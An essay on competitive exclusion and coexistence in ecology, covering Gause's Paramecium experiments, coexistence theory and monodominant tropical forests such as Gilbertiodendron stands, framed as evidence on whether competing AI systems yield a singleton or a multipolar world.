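# When one type takes over: single-species forests, biological invasions, algal blooms and the oxygenation of the atmosphere as evidence about competing AI systems

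## When competitors coexist and when one excludes the rest

Ecologists have studied for about a century what happens when several kinds of organism need the same food, light or space. Sometimes all of them persist, and sometimes one spreads until the others are scarce or gone. Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) argue by analogy that because competition in nature has left many different species in the world, competition among many AI systems should let many of them survive.

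In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of the world it governs. In a multipolar world, several independent powers or AI systems persist and none controls the rest. The argument from nature is that competition leads to a multipolar world.

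Its premise is only sometimes true. Competition preserves several types under some conditions and eliminates all but one under others. A type here is anything that competes and multiplies, such as a species, a strain of bacteria or a family of AI models. Ecologists know a fair amount about which conditions lead to which outcome, and much of that knowledge goes back to test-tube experiments in Moscow.

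### Gause's test tubes

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the biologist Georgy Gause asked whether one species drives out the other or the two reach a balance once they have taken up all the available food. He put twenty *Paramecium caudatum* and twenty of the smaller *P. aurelia*, both single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, into 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution with a measured dose of bacteria that could not multiply there. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge and replaced the old liquid with fresh, so that the food supply stayed constant and waste did not build up. He also removed a tenth of the culture each day, counted the organisms in it and threw it away.

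The clearest figures come from a later series in which Gause buffered the solution and reduced the food. Grown alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64, from which Gause inferred that a unit of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *P. aurelia*. When he grew the two together, he found about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum* on the fifth day. By that ratio, the mixture needed as much food as 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly the 105 that the tube supported when *P. aurelia* grew alone.

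From then on, one species could increase only if the other decreased. The daily sample removed a tenth of each. Both grew back, but *P. aurelia*, which bred faster on this diet, regained slightly more than it had lost, and *P. caudatum* dwindled. Gause reported that under these conditions one species always displaced the other completely. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, the loss of one competitor because another uses the same limiting resources more effectively.

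Whether *P. aurelia* has the advantage over *P. caudatum* depends on whether tolerating waste or using food quickly matters more. The bacterium that Gause used as food produces waste that holds *P. caudatum* back. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov found that *P. caudatum* multiplies faster when that bacterium is absent, while *P. aurelia* tolerates waste better.

The famous example of coexistence comes from experiments that Gause published a year later and summarised in a review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*. The tubes held both bacteria and yeast. *P. aurelia* fed mainly on the bacteria floating in the upper part of the liquid, and a third species, *P. bursaria*, fed mainly on the yeast that sank to the bottom, though either could live anywhere in the tube. Both persisted, and when something disturbed their proportions, the mixture usually returned to its old balance. It did not do so from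 some starting mixtures, where the waste products of *P. bursaria* harmed *P. aurelia*.

*P. bursaria* also carries green algae inside its cell, which supply it with sugars. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes a later experiment that tested how these algae affect its competition with two other bacteria-eating species. *P. bursaria* coexisted with them when it had its algae, but without the algae, one competitor excluded the other. Coexistence seems to have depended on this private source of food.

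### The puzzle of the plankton

Tens of species of microscopic algae turn up in a small volume of well-stirred lake water, even though one tube with one diet ends up with one species. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, pointed out that the algae of open water nearly all need light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus and a similar list of minor elements. Wind mixes the water, so there are few separate places to live. Experiments with added nutrients had shown that natural waters are often very short of them in summer, so competition ought to be severe.

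Hutchinson thought that lakes seldom stay the same long enough for competitive exclusion to finish, not that the theory was false. He compared the time one species needs to replace another almost completely with the time the environment takes to change significantly. If replacement is much quicker, exclusion finishes, as in laboratory cultures. If the two times are about equal, conditions start to favour a different species before the first has excluded its competitors. He put plankton and insects that breed several times a year in this group. If replacement takes far longer than the seasons take to change, as with birds and mammals, exclusion can still happen, but the winner has to cope with the full range of seasons. Hutchinson remarked that the great advocates of competitive exclusion had mostly worked in laboratories or on vertebrates, and its leading critics on insects in the field.

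He also suggested other explanations. Some algae need vitamins that others release, so an efficient species can depend on a less efficient one. A predator that eats mainly the stronger competitor can keep the weaker one from being excluded. Some lake plankton may really be bottom-dwelling species from the shore that stray into open water for part of the year. He also saw a problem with the explanation he favoured, constant change. If that alone kept these species together, chance should eliminate some of them fairly often, but the sediments of Linsley Pond in Connecticut contain the same dominant diatoms side by side over centuries or millennia.

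### Growth when rare

Two competing types can coexist stably if each increases in number when a few individuals are introduced into an established population of the other. Neither can then eliminate the other, because whichever becomes scarce recovers. *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects* (Grainger, Letten and colleagues, 2019) uses this criterion, which can be tested by letting one type settle, adding a little of the other, counting whether it increases, and then swapping the roles. *P. bursaria* increases when scarce because the yeast on the bottom of the tube is then mostly uneaten.

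When a single resource limits every species, David Tilman's rule is that the species able to live on the least of it wins, whichever was there first. A species growing alone draws the resource down to the level at which its births just balance its deaths, called R*. Suppose one alga has an R* of 2 micrograms of phosphate per litre and another has an R* of 3. Once the first is established, it holds the lake at 2, where the second dies faster than it divides. If the second is established first, it holds the lake at 3, where a few cells of the first have more phosphate than they need and so increase. Fast growth when phosphate is plentiful helps a species win only to the extent that it lowers its R*.

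The rule no longer implies a single winner when more than one resource is limiting, since one type may get by on the least phosphate and another on the least nitrogen. *P. bursaria*'s algae are an example, and the results in *Ingredients for protist coexistence* agreed with predictions from R*. If the ratio of two resources varies from place to place, many types can each persist somewhere. Tilman considers the theoretical paradox solved, because theorists have many explanations that could work, but he still considers it a mystery how hundreds of plant species actually share a hectare of rainforest.

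### The two-species equations

The Lotka–Volterra equations, which go back to the 1920s and which Gause used, express growth when rare in numbers:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − a₂₁N₁ − a₂₂N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the abundances of the two species, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when nothing limits them. The coefficients a₁₁ and a₂₂ measure how strongly each species slows its own growth, a₁₂ measures how strongly species 2 slows the growth of species 1, and a₂₁ measures the reverse.

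Species 1 on its own settles at N₁ = 1/a₁₁. If a few individuals of species 2 then arrive, N₂ is close to zero and their per-capita growth rate is r₂(1 − a₂₁/a₁₁). This is positive when a₂₁ < a₁₁, so species 2 can invade if species 1 limits its own growth more than it limits the growth of species 2. By the same reasoning, species 1 can invade a population of species 2 when a₁₂ < a₂₂. The two species coexist stably when both inequalities hold.

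Peter Chesson, an ecologist at the University of Arizona, rewrote this pair of inequalities so as to separate how much two species depend on the same things from how strong each of them is. Niche overlap is

ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂),

which is 0 when the species do not affect each other and 1 when, on average, they limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves. The competitive advantage of species 1 over species 2 is κ₁/κ₂, which for these equations works out at √(a₂₁a₂₂ / a₁₁a₁₂). Most ecologists call it the average fitness ratio. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) argues that the usual name misleads, since the quantity is only what remains after one rearranges the inequalities to isolate ρ, and favours "competitive advantage". Chesson's condition for coexistence is then

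ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

The more two species overlap, the smaller the advantage one needs to exclude the other. At an overlap of 0.5, they can coexist until one has twice the strength of the other. At 0.9, the limit is about 1.11 times the strength. At 1, any advantage is enough for exclusion.

Three worked cases, all with a₁₁ = a₂₂ = 1, show the possible outcomes.

| a₁₂ | a₂₁ | ρ | 1/ρ | κ₁/κ₂ | Growth of species 1 when rare | Growth of species 2 when rare | Outcome |
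|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 1.15 | +0.4r₁ | +0.2r₂ | Both persist |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.41 | +0.4r₁ | −0.2r₂ | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 0.75 | 1.12 | −0.2r₁ | −0.5r₂ | Priority effect |

With a₁₂ = 0.6 and a₂₁ = 0.8, the populations settle at about 0.77 and 0.38 whenever both species are present at the start. If a₂₁ rises to 1.2, species 2 can no longer grow when rare, so species 1 excludes it and settles at an abundance of 1, even if species 1 started with only a few individuals.

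With a₁₂ = 1.2 and a₂₁ = 1.5, each species harms the other more than it harms itself, and neither can grow when rare. Whichever becomes abundant first keeps the other out, which is called a priority effect. The winner need not start in the majority. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, species 1 wins whenever it starts with more than two sevenths of the total, because it is the stronger competitor. Below that share, species 2 wins.

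Many biologists use "priority effect" more broadly. Stroud, Delory and colleagues (2024), in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*, apply the term wherever the order of arrival changes how species affect one another. Gut bacteria show why the difference matters. *Experimental evaluation of ecological principles to understand and modulate the outcome* reports that strains of *Bacteroides vulgatus*, which can live on a wide range of foods, did not exclude each other, although a strain that arrived first reached higher numbers. Strains of *Akkermansia muciniphila*, which is confined to the mucus layer, did exclude each other.

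Grainger and colleagues tested how common the stricter kind of priority effect is, in which neither type can invade the other. They paired four yeasts that live in flower nectar in every combination under six mixtures of sugar and acidity, and 32 of the 36 contests were usable. In 19, one yeast could invade and the other could not. In 13, neither could, and in none could both. Fewer than half of these results were statistically clear (8 of the 19 and 6 of the 13), so the exact proportions deserve little weight. More sugar brought the yeasts closer together in competitive strength, which led to more priority effects. Making rivals more equal helps them coexist only if each also limits itself more than it limits the other. Otherwise, it makes the outcome depend on which arrived first.

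Gause's figures make a good check on Chesson's condition. His two species ate the same food, so he took their effects on each other from their relative food needs, 1.64 and 0.61. Those numbers multiply to 1, which means complete niche overlap, and the competitive advantage they imply is also 1, so neither species is favoured. Once the daily loss of a tenth is included, *P. aurelia*, the faster breeder, has an advantage of about 1.04, which is enough to exclude the other species when overlap is complete. This estimate is rough, because Gause warned that the coefficients shifted as the cultures grew.

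All of this holds for two species whose growth roughly follows the Lotka–Volterra pattern. Real communities contain many species, and *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* (2022) notes that the theory for many species needs different mathematical objects. The coefficients also depend on the surroundings, so two species that coexist in one environment may not coexist in another. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* used the coexistence condition to forecast the temperature at which one fruit fly, *Drosophila pandora*, would exclude another, *D. pallidifrons*.

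### What "dominance" can mean

One species can make up a very large share of the living matter without excluding its rivals. In the first worked case, species 1 ends with two thirds of the total, and species 2 is in no danger of exclusion. If the two species were trees, many ecologists would call the stand monodominant, as some tropical forests are, because the traditional threshold is 60% of the canopy. If a₁₂ is 0.1 and a₂₁ is 0.95, species 1 settles at about 95% of the total, but species 2 can still recover from any setback.

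To say that rivals have disappeared is a stronger claim than to say they have become rare, and it is harder to establish. Hutchinson imagined a lake of one square kilometre in which some alga is down to one cell per litre in the top metre of water. Ordinary sampling would hardly detect it, yet there would still be a billion cells. If births and deaths were evenly matched, it would take over a million years for the alga's risk of extinction by chance to reach even 1%. An alga this rare could still regrow if conditions changed.

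A type can also control its environment without being numerous. Gause describes how a colleague, Duplakov, hung glass plates in Lake Glubokoe near Moscow and watched what settled on them. *Vorticella*, a tiny animal-like organism that feeds on drifting particles, multiplied quickly until threads of green algae grew up around it. The algae stopped the water from circulating, so the particles no longer reached *Vorticella*, though the algae neither ate it nor took its food. Ecologists would class this as environmental modification, in which a type changes its surroundings in ways that alter which types can live there.

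Bostrom defines a singleton in terms of control. One family of AI models might do most of the world's work and still be unable to stop others from growing, which would make the world lopsided but multipolar. A singleton could also permit any number of lesser systems to exist. So the fact that one species makes up 90% of a forest is less direct evidence about whether AI will produce a singleton than the high percentage might lead one to think.

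### The area and the period observed

Whether one type has excluded another depends on where the observer draws the boundary. Gause grew *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* together in tubes that each offered a single niche. In nature, he thought, each would win in a different niche, so closely related species could live in the same community. If a shelf held a hundred tubes, half with conditions that suit *P. caudatum* and half with conditions that suit *P. aurelia*, each tube would end with one species, but the shelf as a whole would still hold both.

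Field studies have the same problem. Chesson, Chao and Song (2014), in *Diversity maintenance*, observe that ecologists usually study coexistence on small areas of habitat and assume that those areas hold self-sustaining communities. If that assumption is wrong, the results can mislead. A losing species may survive in a plot only because seeds keep blowing in from elsewhere, or a species may vanish from the plot while it thrives a kilometre away. A type that began rare or local has fully taken over only if it has replaced most of its rivals across the whole community, including in their refuges.

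Exclusion can also be too slow to notice. A species that can grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year when unhindered will, once rare, shrink by about 1% a year against an established rival with a₁₁ = 1 and a₂₁ = 1.01. After ten years it has lost a tenth of its numbers, which would be hard to tell from noise in most surveys, and it takes nearly 700 years to fall a thousandfold. Ecologists who see both species throughout their careers may well call this coexistence. In *Mechanisms of Maintenance of Species Diversity* (2000), Chesson classes such slow decay separately, as unstable coexistence. In a finite population, random births and deaths can also remove one species even where the equations predict that both persist. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population* (2019) calculates how the average time to that loss depends on niche overlap.

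A short period of observation can also make a temporary surge look permanent. By the height of summer, algae had driven *Vorticella* off Duplakov's glass plates. Towards autumn the algae finished their cycle and died back, and *Vorticella* multiplied again.

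## Tropical forests dominated by one tree species

One hectare (100 metres by 100 metres) of lowland tropical forest can hold more than 250 tree species, while a hectare of temperate forest usually holds 20 or 30. Yet in the monodominant forests found in parts of the Congo Basin, and in smaller areas of South America and Asia, a person can walk for kilometres under a canopy made up almost entirely of one species.

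### Why these forests are a puzzle

In the early 1970s, the ecologists Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell separately proposed that natural enemies keep tropical forests diverse. Many insects and diseases attack only one tree species or a few related ones, and they gather where that species is common. A seed that falls beneath its parent therefore lands where its enemies are concentrated, while a seed of another species can grow there fairly safely. Each tree species then limits its own numbers more than those of its neighbours, so any species that becomes scarce should recover.

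If that effect were strong everywhere, no tree species could keep replacing itself over a large area. Torti, Coley and Kursar (2001) write in *Causes and Consequences of Monodominance in Tropical Lowland Forests* that explanations of tropical diversity either leave out monodominant forests or predict that they should not exist.

Some of these forests are easy to explain because the dominance is temporary. Some trees quickly colonise open ground after a storm or fire and form a nearly pure canopy, but their own seedlings cannot grow in its shade. Other species grow up underneath and replace the first generation. In a persistently monodominant forest, most seedlings and saplings belong to the same species as the canopy, so the species can replace itself.

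Ground conditions that few trees can tolerate also partly explain some cases of persistent dominance. *Mora excelsa* forms stands along rivers in Guyana, and *Prioria copaifera* does so in Panamanian swamps, where many species would drown. The explanation is only partial because other species that tolerate flooding are rare in these stands. The hardest cases to explain are on well-drained land next to ordinary mixed forest. The best studied is that of *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei*, a tall tree in the legume family.

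### How Gilbertiodendron changes the ground beneath it

*Gilbertiodendron* forms stands from south-eastern Nigeria to the Ituri Forest in north-eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to Torti and colleagues, some cover hundreds of square kilometres, with *Gilbertiodendron* making up more than 90% of the canopy. In *The spatial propagation and increasing dominance of Gilbertiodendron dewevrei*, Glick, Umunay and colleagues (2023) report lower figures of 63–90% of the canopy, in blocks of up to several thousand hectares (tens of square kilometres).

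Natural enemies do attack this tree. In the Ituri Forest, Terese Hart found that animals ate large numbers of its seeds after a year of heavy fruiting, and that seeds survived best just beyond the area where the adults drop most of them. Its young leaves suffer more damage than those of any other species surveyed there. This is roughly what Janzen and Connell would expect, so something else must outweigh the damage.

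Torti and colleagues thought that the adult trees change conditions on the forest floor in ways that harm other species' seedlings more than their own, a case of environmental modification. They worked at Ituri between 1995 and 1997 and began by measuring light. A climber from the local Mbuti people fixed one sensor above the canopy, and two more lay on the forest floor. An average of 0.57% of full sunlight reached the ground at five sites under *Gilbertiodendron*, compared with 1.15% at five sites in mixed forest. The mixed-forest figure is within the range of 1.0% to 3.8% that other researchers had reported for tropical and temperate forests. The mixed forest also had brighter flecks of sun, and its light varied more from place to place.

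A seedling that barely survives at 1% of full sunlight may well die at half that. It is also less likely to get light from a gap in the canopy, because *Gilbertiodendron* stands have fewer and smaller gaps. However, part of the darkness at Ituri may be due to *Scaphopetalum*, a small tree that fills the understory there. Vierling and Wessman measured 1.2% under *Gilbertiodendron* in a forest in the Republic of the Congo that lacks *Scaphopetalum*, but their sensors were three metres above the ground, which may also explain the difference.

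Dead leaves lie almost three times as deep under *Gilbertiodendron* as in mixed forest. Traps caught similar amounts in the two forests over ten weeks, so the trees do not seem to shed more leaves, and the leaves probably rot more slowly. Torti and colleagues divided the mass of litter on the ground by the rate at which new litter fell, and estimated that litter took 7.1 months to turn over under *Gilbertiodendron* and 3.2 months in mixed forest.

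Fallen leaves seem to decay slowly in *Gilbertiodendron* forest because of conditions there, not because the tree's own leaves are tough. Torti and colleagues filled 60 mesh bags with *Gilbertiodendron* leaves and 60 with leaves from mixed-forest trees, then put half of each kind in *Gilbertiodendron* forest and half in mixed forest. Over ten weeks, both kinds decomposed two to three times faster in the mixed forest, and within either forest the two kinds did not differ significantly.

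It is not clear what about the place makes leaves decay slowly under *Gilbertiodendron*. Surveys of equal size found 2,440 insects, mites and other small invertebrates in the litter there and 11,492 in the litter of mixed forest. These animals help to break leaves down, but their scarcity could as easily be a result of the conditions under *Gilbertiodendron* as a cause of the slow decay.

Leaves that rot slowly also release their nitrogen slowly. Torti and colleagues set out bags of resin beads that capture ammonium and nitrate, two forms of nitrogen that plants can absorb. The beads under *Gilbertiodendron* captured about a third as much nitrogen as those in mixed forest. The difference is large, but all the sampling points in each forest were along a single line, so the comparison is between only two strips of ground.

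Civil war cut the fieldwork short, so the litter traps missed the dry season, when some trees in the mixed forest shed their leaves. Torti and colleagues had also planned to collect mesh bags of leaves every ten weeks for a year, but managed only the first collection. A difference between the two kinds of leaf might have appeared later, once the parts that rot easily had gone.

Shade and deep litter favour *Gilbertiodendron* only if its seedlings cope with them better than those of other species. Its seeds weigh about 18 grams when dry, more than those of any other shade-tolerant species that had been studied at Ituri at the time, and give the seedlings reserves for pushing through the litter and surviving in the shade. Over ten years, *Gilbertiodendron* saplings survived better than those of *Julbernardia seretii*, another canopy tree. The pods burst and throw most seeds only a few metres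 past the edge of the crown, so the young trees tend to come up where adults already shade the ground.

The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker. Torti and colleagues measured the conditions under *Gilbertiodendron*, but they did not plant different species there and compare how they fared. A preliminary trial suggested that one small-seeded tree, *Uapaca guineensis*, establishes poorly in the litter. They expected *Gilbertiodendron* seedlings to have the advantage but left this for later studies to check. If they were right, then in the two-species equations, *Gilbertiodendron* slows the growth of other species more than it slows its own, despite its enemies.

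### Whether the same traits explain other forests

Torti and colleagues also searched the literature on nine species that dominate well-drained lowland forests, to see whether they share *Gilbertiodendron*'s traits. Five of the nine appear below. "Fungal partners" are ectomycorrhizal fungi, which live on tree roots.

| Trait | *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei* | *Mora excelsa* | *Dryobalanops aromatica* | *Julbernardia seretii* | *Cynometra alexandri* |
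|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep canopy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deep leaf litter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shade-tolerant young | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Large seeds | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Poor dispersal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fungal partners | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seeds escape predators | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Torti and colleagues concluded that a species can dominate without having every trait, but that a few are not enough. *Cynometra* looks like an exception. It has only one trait in the table, poor dispersal, and never dominates at Ituri as *Gilbertiodendron* does, yet it forms the mature forest at Budongo in Uganda. In the 1940s, the forester W. J. Eggeling described it slowly invading mixed forest there. The list of traits therefore describes *Gilbertiodendron* well but does not explain dominance in every species.

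*Monodominance in tropical forests* (Kazmierczak and colleagues, 2016) simulates a forest on a computer. According to *Rarity of monodominance in hyperdiverse Amazonian forests* (ter Steege, Henkel and colleagues, 2019), a species in this model can become monodominant through just two traits, heavy seeds and short dispersal. This makes some intuitive sense, because heavy seeds help seedlings establish themselves and short dispersal concentrates them in one place, so that a patch fills up with a single species.

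A simulation can show that, under its assumptions, two traits are enough for one species to dominate, but not how often they are enough in real forests. When ter Steege and colleagues compared plots across Amazonia, the average seed mass of the trees in a plot had little effect on how strongly one species dominated it. This is a crude test of the model because average seed mass does not measure dispersal, but the result gives no reason to think that heavy seeds usually lead to dominance.

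### Soil, fungi and disturbance

*Soil Does Not Explain Monodominance in a Central African Tropical Forest* (Peh, Sonké and colleagues, 2011) tested a simpler explanation, that *Gilbertiodendron* grows where the soil suits it. The study paired three one-hectare plots of *Gilbertiodendron* with three in nearby mixed forest in the Dja Faunal Reserve in Cameroon, about 1,000 kilometres from Ituri. It compared the texture, acidity, carbon, nitrogen, phosphorus and many other elements of soil sampled down to two metres, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. With only three pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it probably would have detected a sharp change of soil at the edge of each stand.

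Peh and colleagues thought their result was hard to reconcile with the low nitrogen at Ituri. The two findings may be compatible, because Peh and colleagues measured total nitrogen, whereas the resin beads at Ituri captured only forms that plants can take up. Kearsley, Verbeeck and colleagues (2016), in *Functional community structure of African monodominant Gilbertiodendron dewevrei forest*, note that total nitrogen can be a poor guide to how much is available to plants, since fungi may hold some of it.

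Kearsley and colleagues do think location matters. They compared five hectares of each kind of forest at Yangambi, also in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the *Gilbertiodendron* stands grow near streams. The tree has wide vessels that carry a lot of water but probably leave it vulnerable to drought, so growing near a stream would suit it. The upper soil under *Gilbertiodendron* also had less available phosphorus, 6.3 milligrams per kilogram against 8.6 in the mixed forest, and other species growing there had less nitrogen in their leaves than the mixed forest's trees did.

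However, none of the mixed plots at Yangambi was near a stream, so it is hard to separate the effect of the streamside from that of the trees. Kearsley and colleagues themselves suspect that *Gilbertiodendron* and its fungi lowered the supply of nutrients. The tree also dominates hundreds of square kilometres of upland, as ter Steege and colleagues point out, and a preference for streams cannot explain that.

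The fungal explanation starts from a difference between two kinds of root fungi. Most tropical trees have arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which can pass nitrogen to the tree only after other microbes have released it from dead matter. *Gilbertiodendron* and many other monodominant trees have ectomycorrhizal fungi, which can extract nutrients directly from the litter. Where ectomycorrhizal fungi are abundant, they may leave little nitrogen for trees with arbuscular fungi. They may also slow decay by competing with the microbes that rot leaves.

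In *An ectomycorrhizal nitrogen economy facilitates monodominance in a neotropical forest*, Corrales, Mangan and colleagues (2016) argued for a mechanism of this kind in forests of the tree *Oreomunnea*. It would fit the mesh-bag results from Ituri rather well, since leaves of both kinds rotted slowly when surrounded by *Gilbertiodendron* and its fungi.

Torti and colleagues concluded, however, that the fungi are neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance. *Mora excelsa* dominates large forests in Trinidad without them, and a species of *Manilkara* at Ituri has them but never dominates.

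Experiments on *Dicymbe corymbosa*, a monodominant tree in Guyana, have given conflicting results on litter decay. Mayor and Henkel swapped litter between *Dicymbe* forest and mixed forest, and dug trenches in the *Dicymbe* stand to keep the fungi out of some patches. Neither the forest type nor the trenches affected the rate of decay. McGuire and colleagues found slower decay in *Dicymbe* forest, along with fewer species of the fungi that rot dead matter.

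Another hypothesis is that one species takes over wherever a forest goes long enough without disturbance. Falling trees and storms open gaps that fast-growing pioneer species colonise, so competitive exclusion never finishes. Without these interruptions, the most shade-tolerant competitor would eventually win. This resembles Hutchinson's explanation for the variety of plankton, in which changing seasons interrupt competition as treefalls do here. Eggeling's account of Budongo, where the oldest stands had few species, was part of the original evidence for the hypothesis.

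ter Steege and colleagues tested this hypothesis by using the proportion of pioneer trees as a measure of past disturbance. They found monodominance only in plots with very few pioneers, as the hypothesis predicts. But few of their plots had many pioneers to begin with. When they repeatedly drew equal numbers of plots from each level of disturbance, the relationship was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

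*Gilbertiodendron* seems able to become dominant even where gaps open in the canopy. It can grow in deep shade, but it also responds strongly to bright light. In one plot at Ituri, Glick and colleagues saw many new *Gilbertiodendron* stems appear close to where two large ones had died. A long period without large-scale disturbance may matter mainly because the tree spreads so slowly.

### Whether the stands are spreading

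Glick and colleagues estimated the rate of spread from three ten-hectare plots at Ituri. Field teams had mapped and measured every stem at least one centimetre thick in 1994–96, 2001–02 and 2007. Glick and colleagues drew a boundary around each area where *Gilbertiodendron* trunks exceeded a chosen density, and compared the first survey with the last.

In the plot with the youngest patches, *Gilbertiodendron* expanded from about 11% of the area to 15%. In the other two plots, it grew from 65.6% to 68.0% and from 82.1% to 82.4%. Glick and colleagues also divided the boundary of each of five patches into north, south, east and west sections. Of these 20 sections, 15 moved outwards. Ten of the 20 movements were statistically significant, eight of them advances and two retreats. One of the three plots had no significant movement.

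The average advance was 0.31 metres a year, with a margin of error almost as large. At that rate, a stand would take more than 300 years to advance 100 metres. The figure is rough because the sample was only five patches, the density used to define a boundary was a matter of judgement, and the surveys could not record expansion past the edge of a plot. An earlier analysis by Thomas and colleagues gave 0.34 metres a year, but it used two of the same three surveys, so it is not independent confirmation.

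The largest stands are hard to explain at this speed. A circular stand of 100 square kilometres has a radius of about 5.6 kilometres and would take some 18,000 years to grow from a single tree. Charcoal from about 2,000 years ago at Ituri includes *Julbernardia* and *Cynometra* but no *Gilbertiodendron*. Torti and colleagues inferred from this that monodominant forests may come and go. Perhaps the stands began from many scattered patches that merged, or spread faster in the past. *Gilbertiodendron* may also have been there all along without leaving charcoal in the samples.

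Evidence from elsewhere suggests that such a forest can last. In *Tropical monodominant forest resilience to climate change in Central Africa*, Tovar and colleagues (2019) used a 2,700-year pollen record and described a *Gilbertiodendron* forest as resilient. The pollen and charcoal records may both be accurate for their own sites. Together, they suggest that one species' dominance can persist for many generations of trees without being permanent everywhere.

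Sharp boundaries between two forests on similar soil also raise the possibility of alternative stable states, in which either forest could maintain itself on the same ground and history would determine which one is there. This would be a priority effect on the scale of a landscape. *Gilbertiodendron* would keep other species out with shade and litter, and the mixed forest would somehow keep *Gilbertiodendron* out.

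An advancing edge does not rule this out. It shows that *Gilbertiodendron* can increase next to an existing stand, but not that a lone tree could start a new stand in the middle of mixed forest. In theory, the stronger of two types can advance along its border even when neither can grow from very low numbers. Its patch has to be large enough, because a very small one has rivals close by on every side. Gandhi and colleagues called this minimum size the critical nucleus size.

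Glick and colleagues think that these dynamics occur in Ituri, and that the critical size for *Gilbertiodendron* is quite small. If so, mixed forest is not very stable wherever the seeds can reach it, and poor dispersal may protect it more than competition does. One could test this by planting *Gilbertiodendron* in groups of different sizes, far from any existing stand, and following them for decades. Neither Torti and colleagues nor Glick and colleagues ran such an experiment.

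Glick and colleagues knew of little or no evidence that any other species replaces *Gilbertiodendron* without a major disturbance. This is consistent with *Gilbertiodendron* forest being a stable state, but a few decades of observation cover only a small part of the life of such a forest.

### How rare monodominance is

The survey by ter Steege and colleagues is the best evidence of how rare these forests are in Amazonia. They combined 1,946 plots, typically of about a hectare, and counted the trees with trunks at least ten centimetres thick. In 50 plots (2.6%), one species made up at least half of the trees. In 19 plots (1.0%), one species passed the traditional threshold of 60%. Only 26 of roughly 5,000 species made up at least half of the trees in any plot, and 97% never reached a fifth.

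These percentages depend on where people set up plots. ter Steege and colleagues believe that most teams neither sought out nor avoided single-species stands, but their data lack several trees known to dominate parts of Guyana, Venezuela and Colombia. The percentages also depend on whether one counts stems or measures the cross-section of the trunks. *Dicymbe corymbosa* sometimes supplies fewer than 60% of the stems in a plot but 80–90% of the total cross-section, because nearly all the largest trees belong to it. The 60% threshold does not mark a natural division, since the plots range smoothly from low dominance to high.

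Across plots in Amazonia, forest type explained 28% of the variation in how strongly one species dominated, whereas region explained only 3%. Dominance was higher in white-sand forests, floodplains and swamps, which together cover about a sixth of Amazonia, than on the ordinary dry ground that covers most of the rest. Few species tolerate the conditions in these habitats. The habitats are also small and scattered, so they lose species by chance and gain new ones slowly, and one species can become dominant partly by luck.

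Most monodominance in Amazonia is therefore rather different from that at Ituri. A palm that fills a swamp may have had few competitors in the first place, whereas *Gilbertiodendron* is displacing an established, species-rich forest. Torti and colleagues suggest that the number of competitors may matter in Africa too. Monodominant forests are scattered across much of the Congo Basin, and African tropical forests have fewer tree species overall than those of the Americas.

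Resprouting was the only individual trait ter Steege and colleagues tested that had a significant link with monodominance. A tree that resprouts grows new stems from its base or roots, even when its crown is undamaged. One of these stems can replace the main trunk when it dies, so the same tree may hold its place indefinitely. *Dicymbe corymbosa* resprouts to an unusual degree, possibly because a fungus often rots the heart of its trunk.

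The result depends on very few genera. Only five in the data resprout in this way, and ter Steege and colleagues counted two of them, *Dicymbe* and *Spirotropis*, as monodominant. A third, the palm *Euterpe*, includes a species on their list of those that made up at least half the stems in a plot, so the link may be slightly stronger than it appears from their count. But most of the 26 species on the list must have become dominant without resprouting.

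The same survey found no significant link with ectomycorrhizal fungi. *Dicymbe* was the only genus that both had the fungi and counted as monodominant, an overlap that chance could easily produce. But all the trees that ter Steege and colleagues name as missing from their data have ectomycorrhizal fungi, and a review by Corrales and colleagues found that most well-documented monodominant species have them too. The survey is therefore weak evidence against the fungal explanation.

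### How many other species persist inside a stand

Many other tree species can grow in a forest where *Gilbertiodendron* supplies nearly all the wood. Peh, Sonké and colleagues returned to the paired plots at Dja and identified every tree at least ten centimetres thick. *Mixed-Forest Species Establishment in a Monodominant Forest in Central Africa* (2014) reports 71 species in three hectares of *Gilbertiodendron* forest, including *Gilbertiodendron* itself, and 198 in three hectares of mixed forest.

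*Gilbertiodendron* stands have fewer trees per hectare, which alone should mean somewhat fewer species, but the difference remained after Peh and colleagues allowed for this. They also estimated how many species their samples had missed, which raised the likely totals to about 114 and 308.

Plots with greater dominance did not have fewer species. *Gilbertiodendron* made up 73%, 85% and 97% of the living matter above ground in the three plots, which contained 33, 35 and 39 species. Three plots are too few to establish a trend, but the one-hectare plot with 97% dominance still contained 38 other tree species.

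Together these species made up about 19% of the stems, and two thirds of them had fewer than one tree per hectare. But not all of their trees were likely to die soon, since eighteen species other than *Gilbertiodendron* included trees with trunks at least 40 centimetres thick. Between 2005 and 2013, the three plots gained five species and lost two. Fifteen trees of other species died, and 25 new ones grew past ten centimetres in trunk thickness. Eight years is too short to rule out a slow decline, but these figures do not suggest one.

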